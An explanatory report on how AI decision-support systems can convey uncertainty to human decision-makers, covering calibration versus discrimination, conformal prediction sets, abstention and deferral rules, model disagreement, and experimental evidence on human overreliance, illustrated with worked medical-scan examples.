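# Showing uncertainty, disagreement and abstention to decision-makers: what AI decision support can signal and whether it helps

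## What an AI adviser can signal, and how help is measured

AI decision support is the use of a machine-learning model to advise a person, the decision-maker, who makes the final choice. Hospitals use it for diagnosis and treatment, lenders for loan applications, employers for hiring, and some courts for bail. A common reason for keeping a person in charge is to catch the model's mistakes, which works only if the decision-maker can tell good advice from bad. One way to help is to show how much to trust the advice in each case.

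Take a doctor looking at a chest scan with a small shadow on one lung. A model has processed the same scan, and its screen could show any of five things:

- A bare answer: "cancer".
- An answer with a confidence score, which is a number or label for how likely the answer is to be right: "cancer, 80%".
- A short list: "cancer, tuberculosis or an old scar". The list is a prediction set if its designers built it to include the right answer at a stated rate, say nine times in ten.
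- A split vote: of five models, three give cancer and two give scar. This is model disagreement, and repeated runs of a single model can produce it too.
- No answer. This is abstention. If the system also explicitly hands the case to a person, it is deferral.

If the question were how wide the shadow is, the adviser could give a range, such as 8 to 12 millimetres, instead of a short list. This report uses "confidence envelope" for any range, band or set of answers that replaces a single answer and comes with a stated chance of containing the truth. The term is not standard, and statisticians have separate names for the different kinds, such as confidence interval, prediction interval and prediction set. An envelope's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the truth. High coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a list of every known lung disease would always include the right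 one, but such a list would not help anyone.

Abstention involves a similar trade-off, between making fewer errors and answering more cases. In selective prediction, a model answers only some cases, chosen to keep errors among them low. The answer rate is the share of cases it answers. A model that answers only the easiest tenth of scans may almost never be wrong but save the doctor very little work.

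### Two ways for a confidence score to fail

When an AI adviser shows a doctor "80%" beside "cancer", about 80% of all the answers it marks 80% should be right. This match between stated confidence and actual frequency is called calibration, and it may be poor. The number may also not help the doctor find the model's errors. That depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their values. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the psychologists' term for discrimination, "sensitivity".

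A score can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and it can discriminate without being well calibrated. Suppose the model is right on 80 of every 100 scans and shows 80% on all 100. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the 20 errors. Now suppose the model shows 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one. A doctor who takes the 95% at face value will trust answers that are all wrong, while a colleague who has learned the pattern can catch every mistake. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes how these failures affect the user. With poor calibration the user misreads the score, and with zero discrimination the score contains no information to read.

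### Noise in the world and gaps in the model

A low score also doesn't show why the model is unsure. Researchers usually separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world. For example, an early tumour and an old scar may look identical on this scan, and no amount of training on such scans would enable the model to tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance because its training scans included almost no tuberculosis. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, the sensible step for the doctor is a different test, perhaps a biopsy, but if it is epistemic, it may be enough to ask a colleague who has seen more tuberculosis.

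Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends partly on the model. A coin toss normally counts as pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. More generally, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that a model that tracks more variables can turn apparent noise into structure. If the lung model also had last year's scan, the scar that has not grown might stop looking like a tumour. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools of thought on whether the original doubt was noise. One says it was, because that model could not have removed it, and the other says it was not, because a better choice of model could.

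The usual shorthand for epistemic uncertainty, "the reducible kind", also obscures which data would reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates gaps that more data of the same sort will close from gaps that only data from a different source will close. If a hospital buys a new scanner, another hundred thousand images from the old one may not reduce the model's uncertainty about images from the new one.

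### Following advice, and the experiment that tests it

Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a doctor who distrusts a system may still follow it for lack of time. One suspected cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and neglect contrary evidence, even when it is in plain sight. Automation bias also covers errors of omission, as when a doctor misses a second shadow on a scan because the software did not mark it.

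Most experiments on these behaviours use the judge–advisor system, a design borrowed from psychologists who studied advice between people. The "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" only recommends. In the scan case, the doctor reads the image alone and records a diagnosis, then sees the model's output, then records a final diagnosis. The researchers know the true answer and can show different displays to different groups.

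The obvious measure is final accuracy. Recording the person's answer before they see the advice makes two finer measures possible. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines the first as how often people switch to the right answer when they started out wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often people keep their answer when they started out right and the advice was wrong. A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both.

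Real scores are much lower. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was 86% accurate, but they picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. People who saw only the model's answer switched to right advice 30% of the time and kept their own right answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy changed little, from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. A second group also saw the words that had driven the model's answer. They switched to right advice 39% of the time, a borderline significant difference, and kept their own right answers about as often as the first group. Most of this would not be visible from final accuracy alone. The 50% error rate is artificial, though, and people might well behave differently if the model were wrong at its usual rate of 14%.

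Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note two drawbacks of asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's output. In many real settings nobody records an independent judgment first, and people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. Without a first answer, however, it is hard to tell how much the advice influenced people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that a simple count of accepted advice mixes real reliance with cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. Despite these drawbacks, 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used the answer–advice–answer order.

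The same review shows that researchers still don't agree on how to score overreliance. If the doctor's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, an older scheme counts the case as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Two papers could therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour.

Some decisions neither follow nor reject the AI's advice, so a measure with only those two categories cannot classify them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with clinicians, some participants who received a poor recommendation chose a treatment close to it instead of adopting or discarding it. These treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further from the recommendation.

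### Why more agreement is not better judgment

Agreement with the AI does not by itself show that the advice is working. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten yes-or-no decisions, of which the model gets seven right. If each decision is whether a scan shows cancer, a doctor who overrides a wrong answer is automatically right.

| Scans on which the doctor follows the AI | AI errors caught (of 3) | Right advice rejected (of 7) | Final answers right |
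|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The first four doctors agree with the model equally often, but their scores range from all ten right to fewer than five. The fifth agrees every time and gets seven right, three fewer than the first. The last two rows matter most for judging a display. Doctors might get five of ten right with an old screen and six with either of two new ones. With one new screen, they would follow nearly all of the model's answers and catch none of its errors. With the other, they would catch every error but reject four correct answers. Both screens would improve accuracy by the same amount while having opposite effects on how much doctors rely on the model.

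If a doctor cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy rises steadily as the doctor agrees with the model more often, up to the model's own accuracy of 70%. A display that only makes people more compliant can therefore raise accuracy, but not above 70%. To beat the model, the doctor has to reject its advice when it is wrong.

Measuring only accuracy can miss opposite effects that cancel each other out. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw predicted outcomes beside the AI's recommendation overrode fewer wrong recommendations and tended to follow more right ones, so their accuracy did not change.

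### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the experiments measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in units of the spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

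The loss depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that shared an interface, a participant pool and an AI accuracy of 73%. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by always following it. In classifying bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice on it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic of the ten scans.

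Results varied widely between experiments, and the average loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as possible diagnoses. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 experiments alone showed no overall gain or loss, but newer evidence suggests this was not the start of an improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself.

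Vaccaro and colleagues give several reasons in the 2024 analysis for keeping the doctor even if the AI alone is often better. Law or ethics may require a person, and a person may prevent rare errors that do far more harm than an average can show. In those settings, improvement over the unaided person is a fair standard. But doing worse than the AI alone still means that decision-makers often reject advice they should take, or take advice they should reject. Surfacing doubt in the right cases seems the natural remedy.

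The same analysis found a result that seems to count against that idea: experiments that displayed the AI's confidence did not differ significantly from those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less effort into the question. That suggestion seems premature, because the comparison covers experiments with different tasks, people and models, and groups them by whether they showed a confidence score without accounting for how good the score was. Confidence scores could help in some settings and do harm in others, and the average would still show no significant difference.

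### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can establish what a signal guarantees. A theorem may prove that a list of diagnoses will include the right one nine times in ten on average, provided new scans resemble those the designers used to set up the system. The theorem doesn't show what a doctor will do with a list of three diagnoses.

Researchers can test a model by checking its scores, lists or votes against scans with known diagnoses. This shows whether the signal carries any information that a decision-maker could use in practice. If researchers also have the doctor's unaided answers, they can measure how well the doctor uses that information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares actual decisions with a benchmark that combines the person's information and the AI's as well as possible. A large gap means that the person received useful information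 but didn't make good use of it.

Only controlled experiments can show that a display caused a change in behaviour, because participants are randomly assigned to see it or not. They also let researchers separate a signal's effect on behaviour from its value as information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and specifications. They arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments matched. Participants who could see a match followed the advice more, although a match did not make the AI more likely to be right. The weakness of such experiments is that they do not closely resemble practice. Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated advice instead of a working AI.

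Studies of systems in use capture conditions that a short experiment leaves out, such as trained staff, heavy workloads, real consequences, and habits that form over months. But they make it harder to tell what caused a change. If diagnoses improve after a hospital switches on confidence scores, the cause may be the scores, a new scanner or a change of staff. It is also harder to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, because a patient cleared by both the doctor and the model may never have the biopsy that would reveal a mistake.

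## What confidence scores, prediction sets and abstention guarantee in theory

### Calibration error

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration for a model that gives each possible answer a probability. The model is calibrated if, for any value b between 0 and 1, an answer given probability b is true in a share b of the cases where the model gives it that probability.

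Calibration matters because a person who knows only a calibrated forecast and wants the best average outcome cannot do better than to act as if the forecast were the true probability. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes this standard result.

Real models usually miss the condition by some margin, and the most common measure of that margin is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between stated confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model reads 100 scans and uses only three confidence levels:

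| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 | 7.5 |

The expected calibration error is 2.0 + 0 + 7.5 = 9.5 percentage points. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so the model's underconfidence at 60% adds to the error just as its overconfidence at 95% does. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence would be 83.5% and accuracy 78%. The error would then be only 5.5 points, because the underconfidence would cancel some of the overconfidence.

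For any decision with bounded stakes, the expected calibration error puts an upper bound on how much a person can lose by trusting the scores. Hullman and colleagues note that this bound is loose, so users may lose little even when a model's calibration error is sizeable.

### Why discrimination matters to the person advised

Of the two models in the previous section, the one with the useless score has a far lower calibration error than the one with the useful score. The first always shows 80% and has a calibration error of zero. The second shows 99% on its 80 right answers and 95% on its 20 wrong ones, which gives gaps of 1 and 95 points and a weighted average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 95 = 19.8.

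Discrimination needs a separate measure, commonly the area under the curve (AUC). Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant score of 80% has an AUC of 0.5, the same as a coin toss, while the 99%/95% model has an AUC of 1, the maximum. The model in the table has an AUC of only 0.55 because its errors are spread over all three confidence levels.

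Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Designers can fix calibration after training by relabelling the scores, such as by showing 100% instead of 99% and 0% instead of 95%. Relabelling cannot help the model that always shows 80%, because it gives its right and wrong answers the same score. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training.

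Li and Steyvers also worked out how much discrimination helps the person advised. Their ideal decision-maker finds the switch point, the confidence level at which the AI and the person are equally accurate, then follows the AI above that level and keeps their own answer below it. If a doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI's "90%" answers are also right 70% of the time, the doctor should switch at 90%. The AI's poor calibration does no harm as long as the doctor knows where to switch.

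If the AI's confidence follows bell curves on a log-odds scale, with a higher average for right answers than for wrong ones, the expected accuracy of the final decision is

c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2.

Here c is the person's accuracy, θ is the AI's accuracy, and d is the distance between the two bell curves in units of their spread. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit means log-odds. The first part covers the cases the person decides, those below the switch point, and the second covers the cases above it that the AI gets right.

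The formula implies that a less accurate AI can be the better one to consult. For a person who is right 60% of the time, consulting an AI that is 75% accurate but has an AUC of only 0.60 gives an expected accuracy of about 75%, hardly better than always following the AI. Consulting an AI that is 65% accurate and has an AUC of 0.90 gives about 78%. The advantage disappears when the person is guessing, because the best policy is then to follow the AI whatever its confidence.

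Li and Steyvers tested the prediction on 110 people recruited online, who watched moving dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer.

| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
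| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, yet it helped them more than a 66% accurate AI with an AUC of 0.89. However, the conditions favoured the theory, because participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials and could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. A doctor who hears about a missed tumour two years later, if at all, has much less chance to find the switch point.

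### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns an existing model's scores into prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. A hospital could use it, for example, to produce lists of diagnoses that include the right one 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes its most widely used version, split conformal prediction.

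1. The hospital collects 99 scans with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. It runs the model on each one and computes a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the patient had cancer and the model gave cancer 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90 as the cut-off. Say this score is 0.85.
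4. For a new scan, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less if that diagnosis were true. In other words, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new scan 0.55 for cancer, 0.21 for tuberculosis, 0.17 for an old scar and 0.07 for pneumonia, the doctor sees "cancer, tuberculosis or an old scar". If it gives another scan 0.93 for cancer, the doctor sees only "cancer".

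The proof ranks the new scan's true score, which nobody knows yet, together with the 99 known ones. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and the true diagnosis is on the list exactly when it does. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, and a small random correction for ties keeps it between 90% and 91%.

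The argument holds even if the model is poor. If its probabilities were random noise, the hospital would still get 90% coverage, but the lists would be long and arbitrary. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) says the method typically works best when the practitioner already has a good model.

The same method can produce ranges. For example, a model might estimate that a shadow is between 8 and 12 millimetres wide. The nonconformity score is how far the true width falls outside the estimated range, or a negative number if it falls inside. If the cut-off is 1.5 millimetres, the hospital extends every range by that amount on both sides, so the doctor sees 6.5 to 13.5 millimetres.

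### What 90% coverage leaves open

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. The exact condition, exchangeability, is that reordering the calibration and new cases together would not change their joint probability. A new scanner or a new disease can break this condition without changing anything on the screen.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the lists always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one, coverage is exactly 90%. A doctor who reads "90%" as the chance for a patient in the small group is wrong, because that patient's chance is zero. Coverage for each individual patient cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about how the data arise. A hospital can guarantee coverage separately for groups it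 names in advance, such as age bands, if it has enough calibration cases in each. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nonetheless describe conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration cases the hospital might have drawn. Once the hospital has fixed its 99 scans, the long-run coverage of its lists will usually be between 85% and 95%, and a hospital with an unlucky draw will stay at the low end until it recalibrates. The range narrows to 88% to 92% with 1,000 calibration cases, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about that many.

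One more trap is that the shortest lists can be wrong more often than the stated rate. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the error rate of one-answer lists when there are only two possible answers:

error rate of one-answer lists = (overall error rate − share of empty lists) / share of one-answer lists.

Suppose a system that classifies scans as "cancer" or "no cancer" has 90% coverage, never gives an empty list, and gives both answers on half of the scans. A list with both answers cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other half, and the one-answer lists are wrong 0.10 / 0.50 = 20% of the time. This is twice the 10% error rate implied by 90% coverage, yet a doctor would probably take a lone "cancer" as the system's surest output.

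List length is generally a coarse signal. With a cut-off of 0.85, a scan scored 0.99 for cancer and one scored 0.86 both produce the list "cancer". List length at a fixed error rate loses information about which cases are more doubtful, and Chau and Zargarbashi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, found that other summaries of the same conformal calculations often recover it.

### Does coverage help anyone choose?

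Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a coverage guarantee does not show which action is best. For example, two scans might both produce the list "cancer, tuberculosis or an old scar". For scan A, the model's probabilities are 0.66 for cancer, 0.17 for tuberculosis and 0.16 for a scar. For scan B, the cancer and scar probabilities are swapped. In this example, an immediate biopsy does 3 units of harm through pain and risk, while waiting does 10 if the patient has cancer and none otherwise. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected harm from waiting is 6.6 for patient A and 1.6 for patient B. Only patient A should have the biopsy, but a doctor who sees only the lists cannot tell the two patients apart.

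Hullman and colleagues describe several ways a doctor could use a list that comes without probabilities. The doctor might choose a diagnosis first and then check that it is listed, or consider only the listed diagnoses and treat them as equally likely. In interviews they cite, clinicians described using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. A perfectly rational doctor could learn from past records how often each list went with each diagnosis, and then compute the best action. Because this doctor would rely on the records, they would have little direct need for the 90% guarantee.

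The objection compares lists with calibrated probabilities, which are themselves hard to obtain. A neural network's raw probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and the data needed to calibrate a full set of them grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Hullman and colleagues also concede that even a calibrated probability has a clear use only if the doctor has no information that the model lacks. If a patient has just mentioned coughing up blood and the model has no record of it, the probability of cancer on the screen is no longer the right one for that patient.

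For one kind of decision-maker, however, the list is the right summary. Kiyani and colleagues consider a person who does not aim for the best average result. This person wants an outcome that will be at least so good with, say, 90% probability, and wants that floor to be as high as possible. If such a person knows only the list, the best rule is to look at the worst result each action could have across the listed conditions, and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Kiyani and colleagues illustrate it with chest X-rays and a table of how good each action is for each condition, on a scale from 0 to 10. For the list "pneumonia or COVID-19" the relevant rows are:

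| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst result | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The rule picks more tests. Kiyani and colleagues also proved that this kind of person loses nothing by receiving a list instead of full probabilities, if the designers build the lists around the person's values. An ordinary conformal list, built without knowing what the actions are worth, has no such guarantee.

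They compared the approach with a policy of acting on calibrated probabilities to get the best average result. The probability-based policy took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The cautious policy, set to 98% coverage, reduced that to below 10%, and its average result was less than 5% worse. Both policies were computer programs, so the comparison shows how useful a list is to someone who follows the rule exactly.

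The cautious rule ignores every condition that is not on the list. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) gives a rule that accounts for those conditions, for a person who wants to limit average loss but has only the list. The rule starts with an action's worst loss across the listed conditions. If the worst loss across the unlisted conditions is higher, the rule adds the difference multiplied by the chance that the true condition is not on the list.

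Wang and Dobriban tried the new rule on the same X-rays, with losses that made serious mistakes about ten times worse. Suppose the list contains only "normal". Doing nothing has a loss of 0 if the patient is healthy and up to 100 otherwise, while more tests have a loss of 6 if the patient is healthy and at most 3 otherwise. With 95% coverage, the new rule scores doing nothing at 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is better than the 6 for tests. With 90% coverage, doing nothing scores 10, so tests are better. The cautious rule would do nothing in both cases, since that has the lowest loss for the only diagnosis on the list. In the experiment, the cautious rule's losses rose sharply as coverage fell, while the new rule's losses stayed stable.

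These results answer the objection for people who can state what each outcome is worth and will follow a fixed rule. They give much less reason to show a doctor a bare list with "90%" beside it. Hullman and colleagues concede that caution may be a reasonable assumption in medicine, that people rarely use probabilities ideally either, and that a list might prompt a doctor to think more broadly. Experiments with people would have to test whether it does.

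### When the system should stay silent

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for abstention in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 10 units, a referral to a specialist as a loss of 2 and a right diagnosis as no loss. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected loss from giving it is 10 × (1 − p). This is less than 2 only if p is above 0.8, so the system should answer when its confidence is above 80% and refer the case otherwise. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from a referral to the loss from an error. If a wrong diagnosis counted as a loss of 100, the threshold would rise to 98%.

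Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as long as the system correctly places it above the threshold of 0.8. Calibration near the threshold does matter, though. The three-level model at the start of this section would answer the 50 scans it marks 95%, at an apparent cost of 0.5 each. Only 80% of those answers are right, so the actual cost is 2 each, the same as referring the scans.

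A confidence threshold works best on ambiguous cases, such as a shadow that could be a tumour or a scar. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish these from novel cases, which look unlike anything in the training data. A model may be confidently wrong about a novel case, and Chow's rule would then accept the answer. Designers therefore often need a separate way to detect novel cases, and disagreement between models is one candidate.

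Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate, and how much accuracy rises in return depends on discrimination. Like the three-level model, a second model is right on 78 of 100 scans and uses the same three levels equally often. It makes 12 of its 22 errors at 60% confidence, 8 at 80% and 2 at 95%, which gives it an AUC of 0.82.

| Answers the system gives | Answer rate | Error rate, AUC 0.55 | Error rate, AUC 0.82 |
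|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 22% | 22% |
| Only those marked 80% or 95% | 80% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Only those marked 95% | 50% | 20% | 4% |

The first model gives up half its answers for almost nothing. The second cuts its error rate by more than four-fifths.

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this trade-off in a 2010 paper on the foundations of selective classification, a field that confusingly calls the answer rate "coverage". They showed that in an idealised setting without noise, a model can avoid all errors by answering only where every rule that fits its training data gives the same answer, though it then answers fewer cases. If some tumours and scars look identical, no such strategy can guarantee zero errors.

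A given system may be unable to achieve some combinations of error rate and abstention rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used conformal prediction to build a system that answers only when the prediction set contains a single answer, and abstains otherwise. With a simple model that classified chemicals as biodegradable or not, the system answered for at most about 40% of the chemicals, whatever error rate they set. A hospital that could refer only a third of its scans could not use a system that abstained that often.

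### Deferring to a particular person

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, which in effect assumes that the specialist is equally good at every case. Learning to defer, an approach that David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2017, drops this assumption. Designers train the system on past human decisions as well as correct answers, so that it can estimate how likely the specialist is to be right on each case.

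In this example, an error still costs 10 and an hour of the specialist's time costs 1. The model is 70% sure of its answer on each of two scans, so answering either one has an expected cost of 3. Specialists are right 95% of the time on scans like the first, so deferring has an expected cost of 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5. They are right only 60% of the time on scans like the second, so deferring has an expected cost of 1 + 10 × 0.40 = 5. A system that has learned to defer hands over the first scan and answers the second, while Chow's rule with an 80% threshold would refer both. Li and Steyvers's switch point also depends on comparing the person's accuracy with the AI's, but there the person makes the comparison.

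In theory, abstention can improve accuracy by a large margin. If the better of the two models in the last table answers only the 50 scans to which it assigns 95% confidence, it gets 48 right. If a doctor working alone would get 40 of the other 50 right, together they get 88 of 100, compared with 78 for the model alone and perhaps 80 for the doctor alone.

Researchers have mostly evaluated selective prediction by collecting the model's answers and people's unaided answers to the same cases, then substituting the person's answer wherever the model would have abstained. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, point out that this method assumes a person who is handed a case decides exactly as they would without AI.

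The assumption that doctors read declined scans as accurately as they would without AI may not hold. A doctor might take a notice that the system has declined to answer as a sign that the case is hard or that the scan shows nothing clear. A doctor who has just followed the model on 20 scans in a row may also look at the next one differently. If the notice led the doctor to get 32 of the 50 declined scans right instead of 40, the total would be 80, no better than the doctor working alone. Only an experiment that compares people who see such a notice with people who have no AI can show how far the assumption holds.

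## What disagreement between models measures

### Why models disagree

Five models that read the same lung scan may disagree because their developers trained them on different patients, chose different designs or started the training from different random numbers. Models may also disagree because they work from different inputs, as in Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment, where one assessment came from photographs and the other from specifications. Even a single language model can give different answers to the same question, because it picks its words partly at random. But consistent answers can still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found a model that was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions it answered consistently.

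Changing only the random start of training can produce very different models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman reported that training a neural network 100 times from different random starts gave 32 distinct solutions with about the same error rate. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, updated the experiment with networks for images, text and sound, and found that equally good models gave some individual cases very different scores.

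Other choices make models more alike. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, point to conventional choices, such as copying a popular design without checking that it suits the task. When many developers make the same conventional choices, their models behave similarly, so a hospital that buys five models from five companies may get fewer than five independent opinions.

How much models disagree depends partly on whether they were trained on the same data. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, generated artificial cases and gave half of them random labels, so that equally good models should split evenly on that half. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases, varying only the settings and random numbers. These trees mostly behaved alike and missed much of the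 disagreement. Just 200 trees, each trained on its own random draw of 800 cases, came much closer to the even split. A hospital that retrains its model by changing only the random numbers could therefore see far too little disagreement.

### Ambiguity in a set of equally good models

A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose accuracy is within a chosen margin ε of the best model's. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. When models in the set give conflicting answers to the same case, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. In 2020, Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed a measure of it called ambiguity, which is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set contradicts a reference model.

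In the table below, five models read ten scans. A plus sign means cancer and a minus sign means no cancer.

| Scan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | |
| Model A | + | + | + | + | − | − | + | − | − | + | 80% |
| Model B | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | + | 80% |
| Model C | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | 70% |
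| Model D | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 80% |
| Model E | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | − | − | + | 70% |

With a margin of 10 percentage points, all five models belong to the Rashomon set. The reference is model A, which the hospital plans to install. At least one other model contradicts A on scans 3, 4, 7 and 9, so the ambiguity is 40%. Yet replacing A with any one of the others would change at most two of the ten answers. Marx and colleagues call this maximum, here 20%, the discrepancy.

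So for four of the ten patients, the answer depends on which model the hospital happened to choose. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the same problem in lending, where an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

Disagreement is only a rough guide to A's mistakes here. A is wrong on one of the four disputed scans and one of the six undisputed ones. The size of the split is more informative, since A is wrong on one of the two scans with a 3–2 vote. On scan 10, all five models give the same wrong answer, so showing disagreement would not warn the doctor. A majority vote gets eight of the ten scans right, the same as A alone.

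Ambiguity calculated from a few models is a lower bound, because adding models can only add conflicts. A modest number of models may still be enough to reveal most conflicts. On a US reoffending dataset, Frohnapfel and colleagues found an ambiguity of 48% with 500 decision trees, compared with 52% for the complete set of more than two million.

Ambiguity can also overstate disagreement. As Hsu and Calmon point out, two models' labels can conflict even when their scores are almost identical, for example when one puts the chance of cancer at 51% and the other at 49%. Both of those scores are close to even odds, which suggests noise in the image. Scores of 95% and 5% would suggest that at least one model has a gap in what it has learned. A screen that shows only a 3–2 vote hides this difference, so it makes sense to show the doctor the scores as well.

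### Why unanimous models can be wrong

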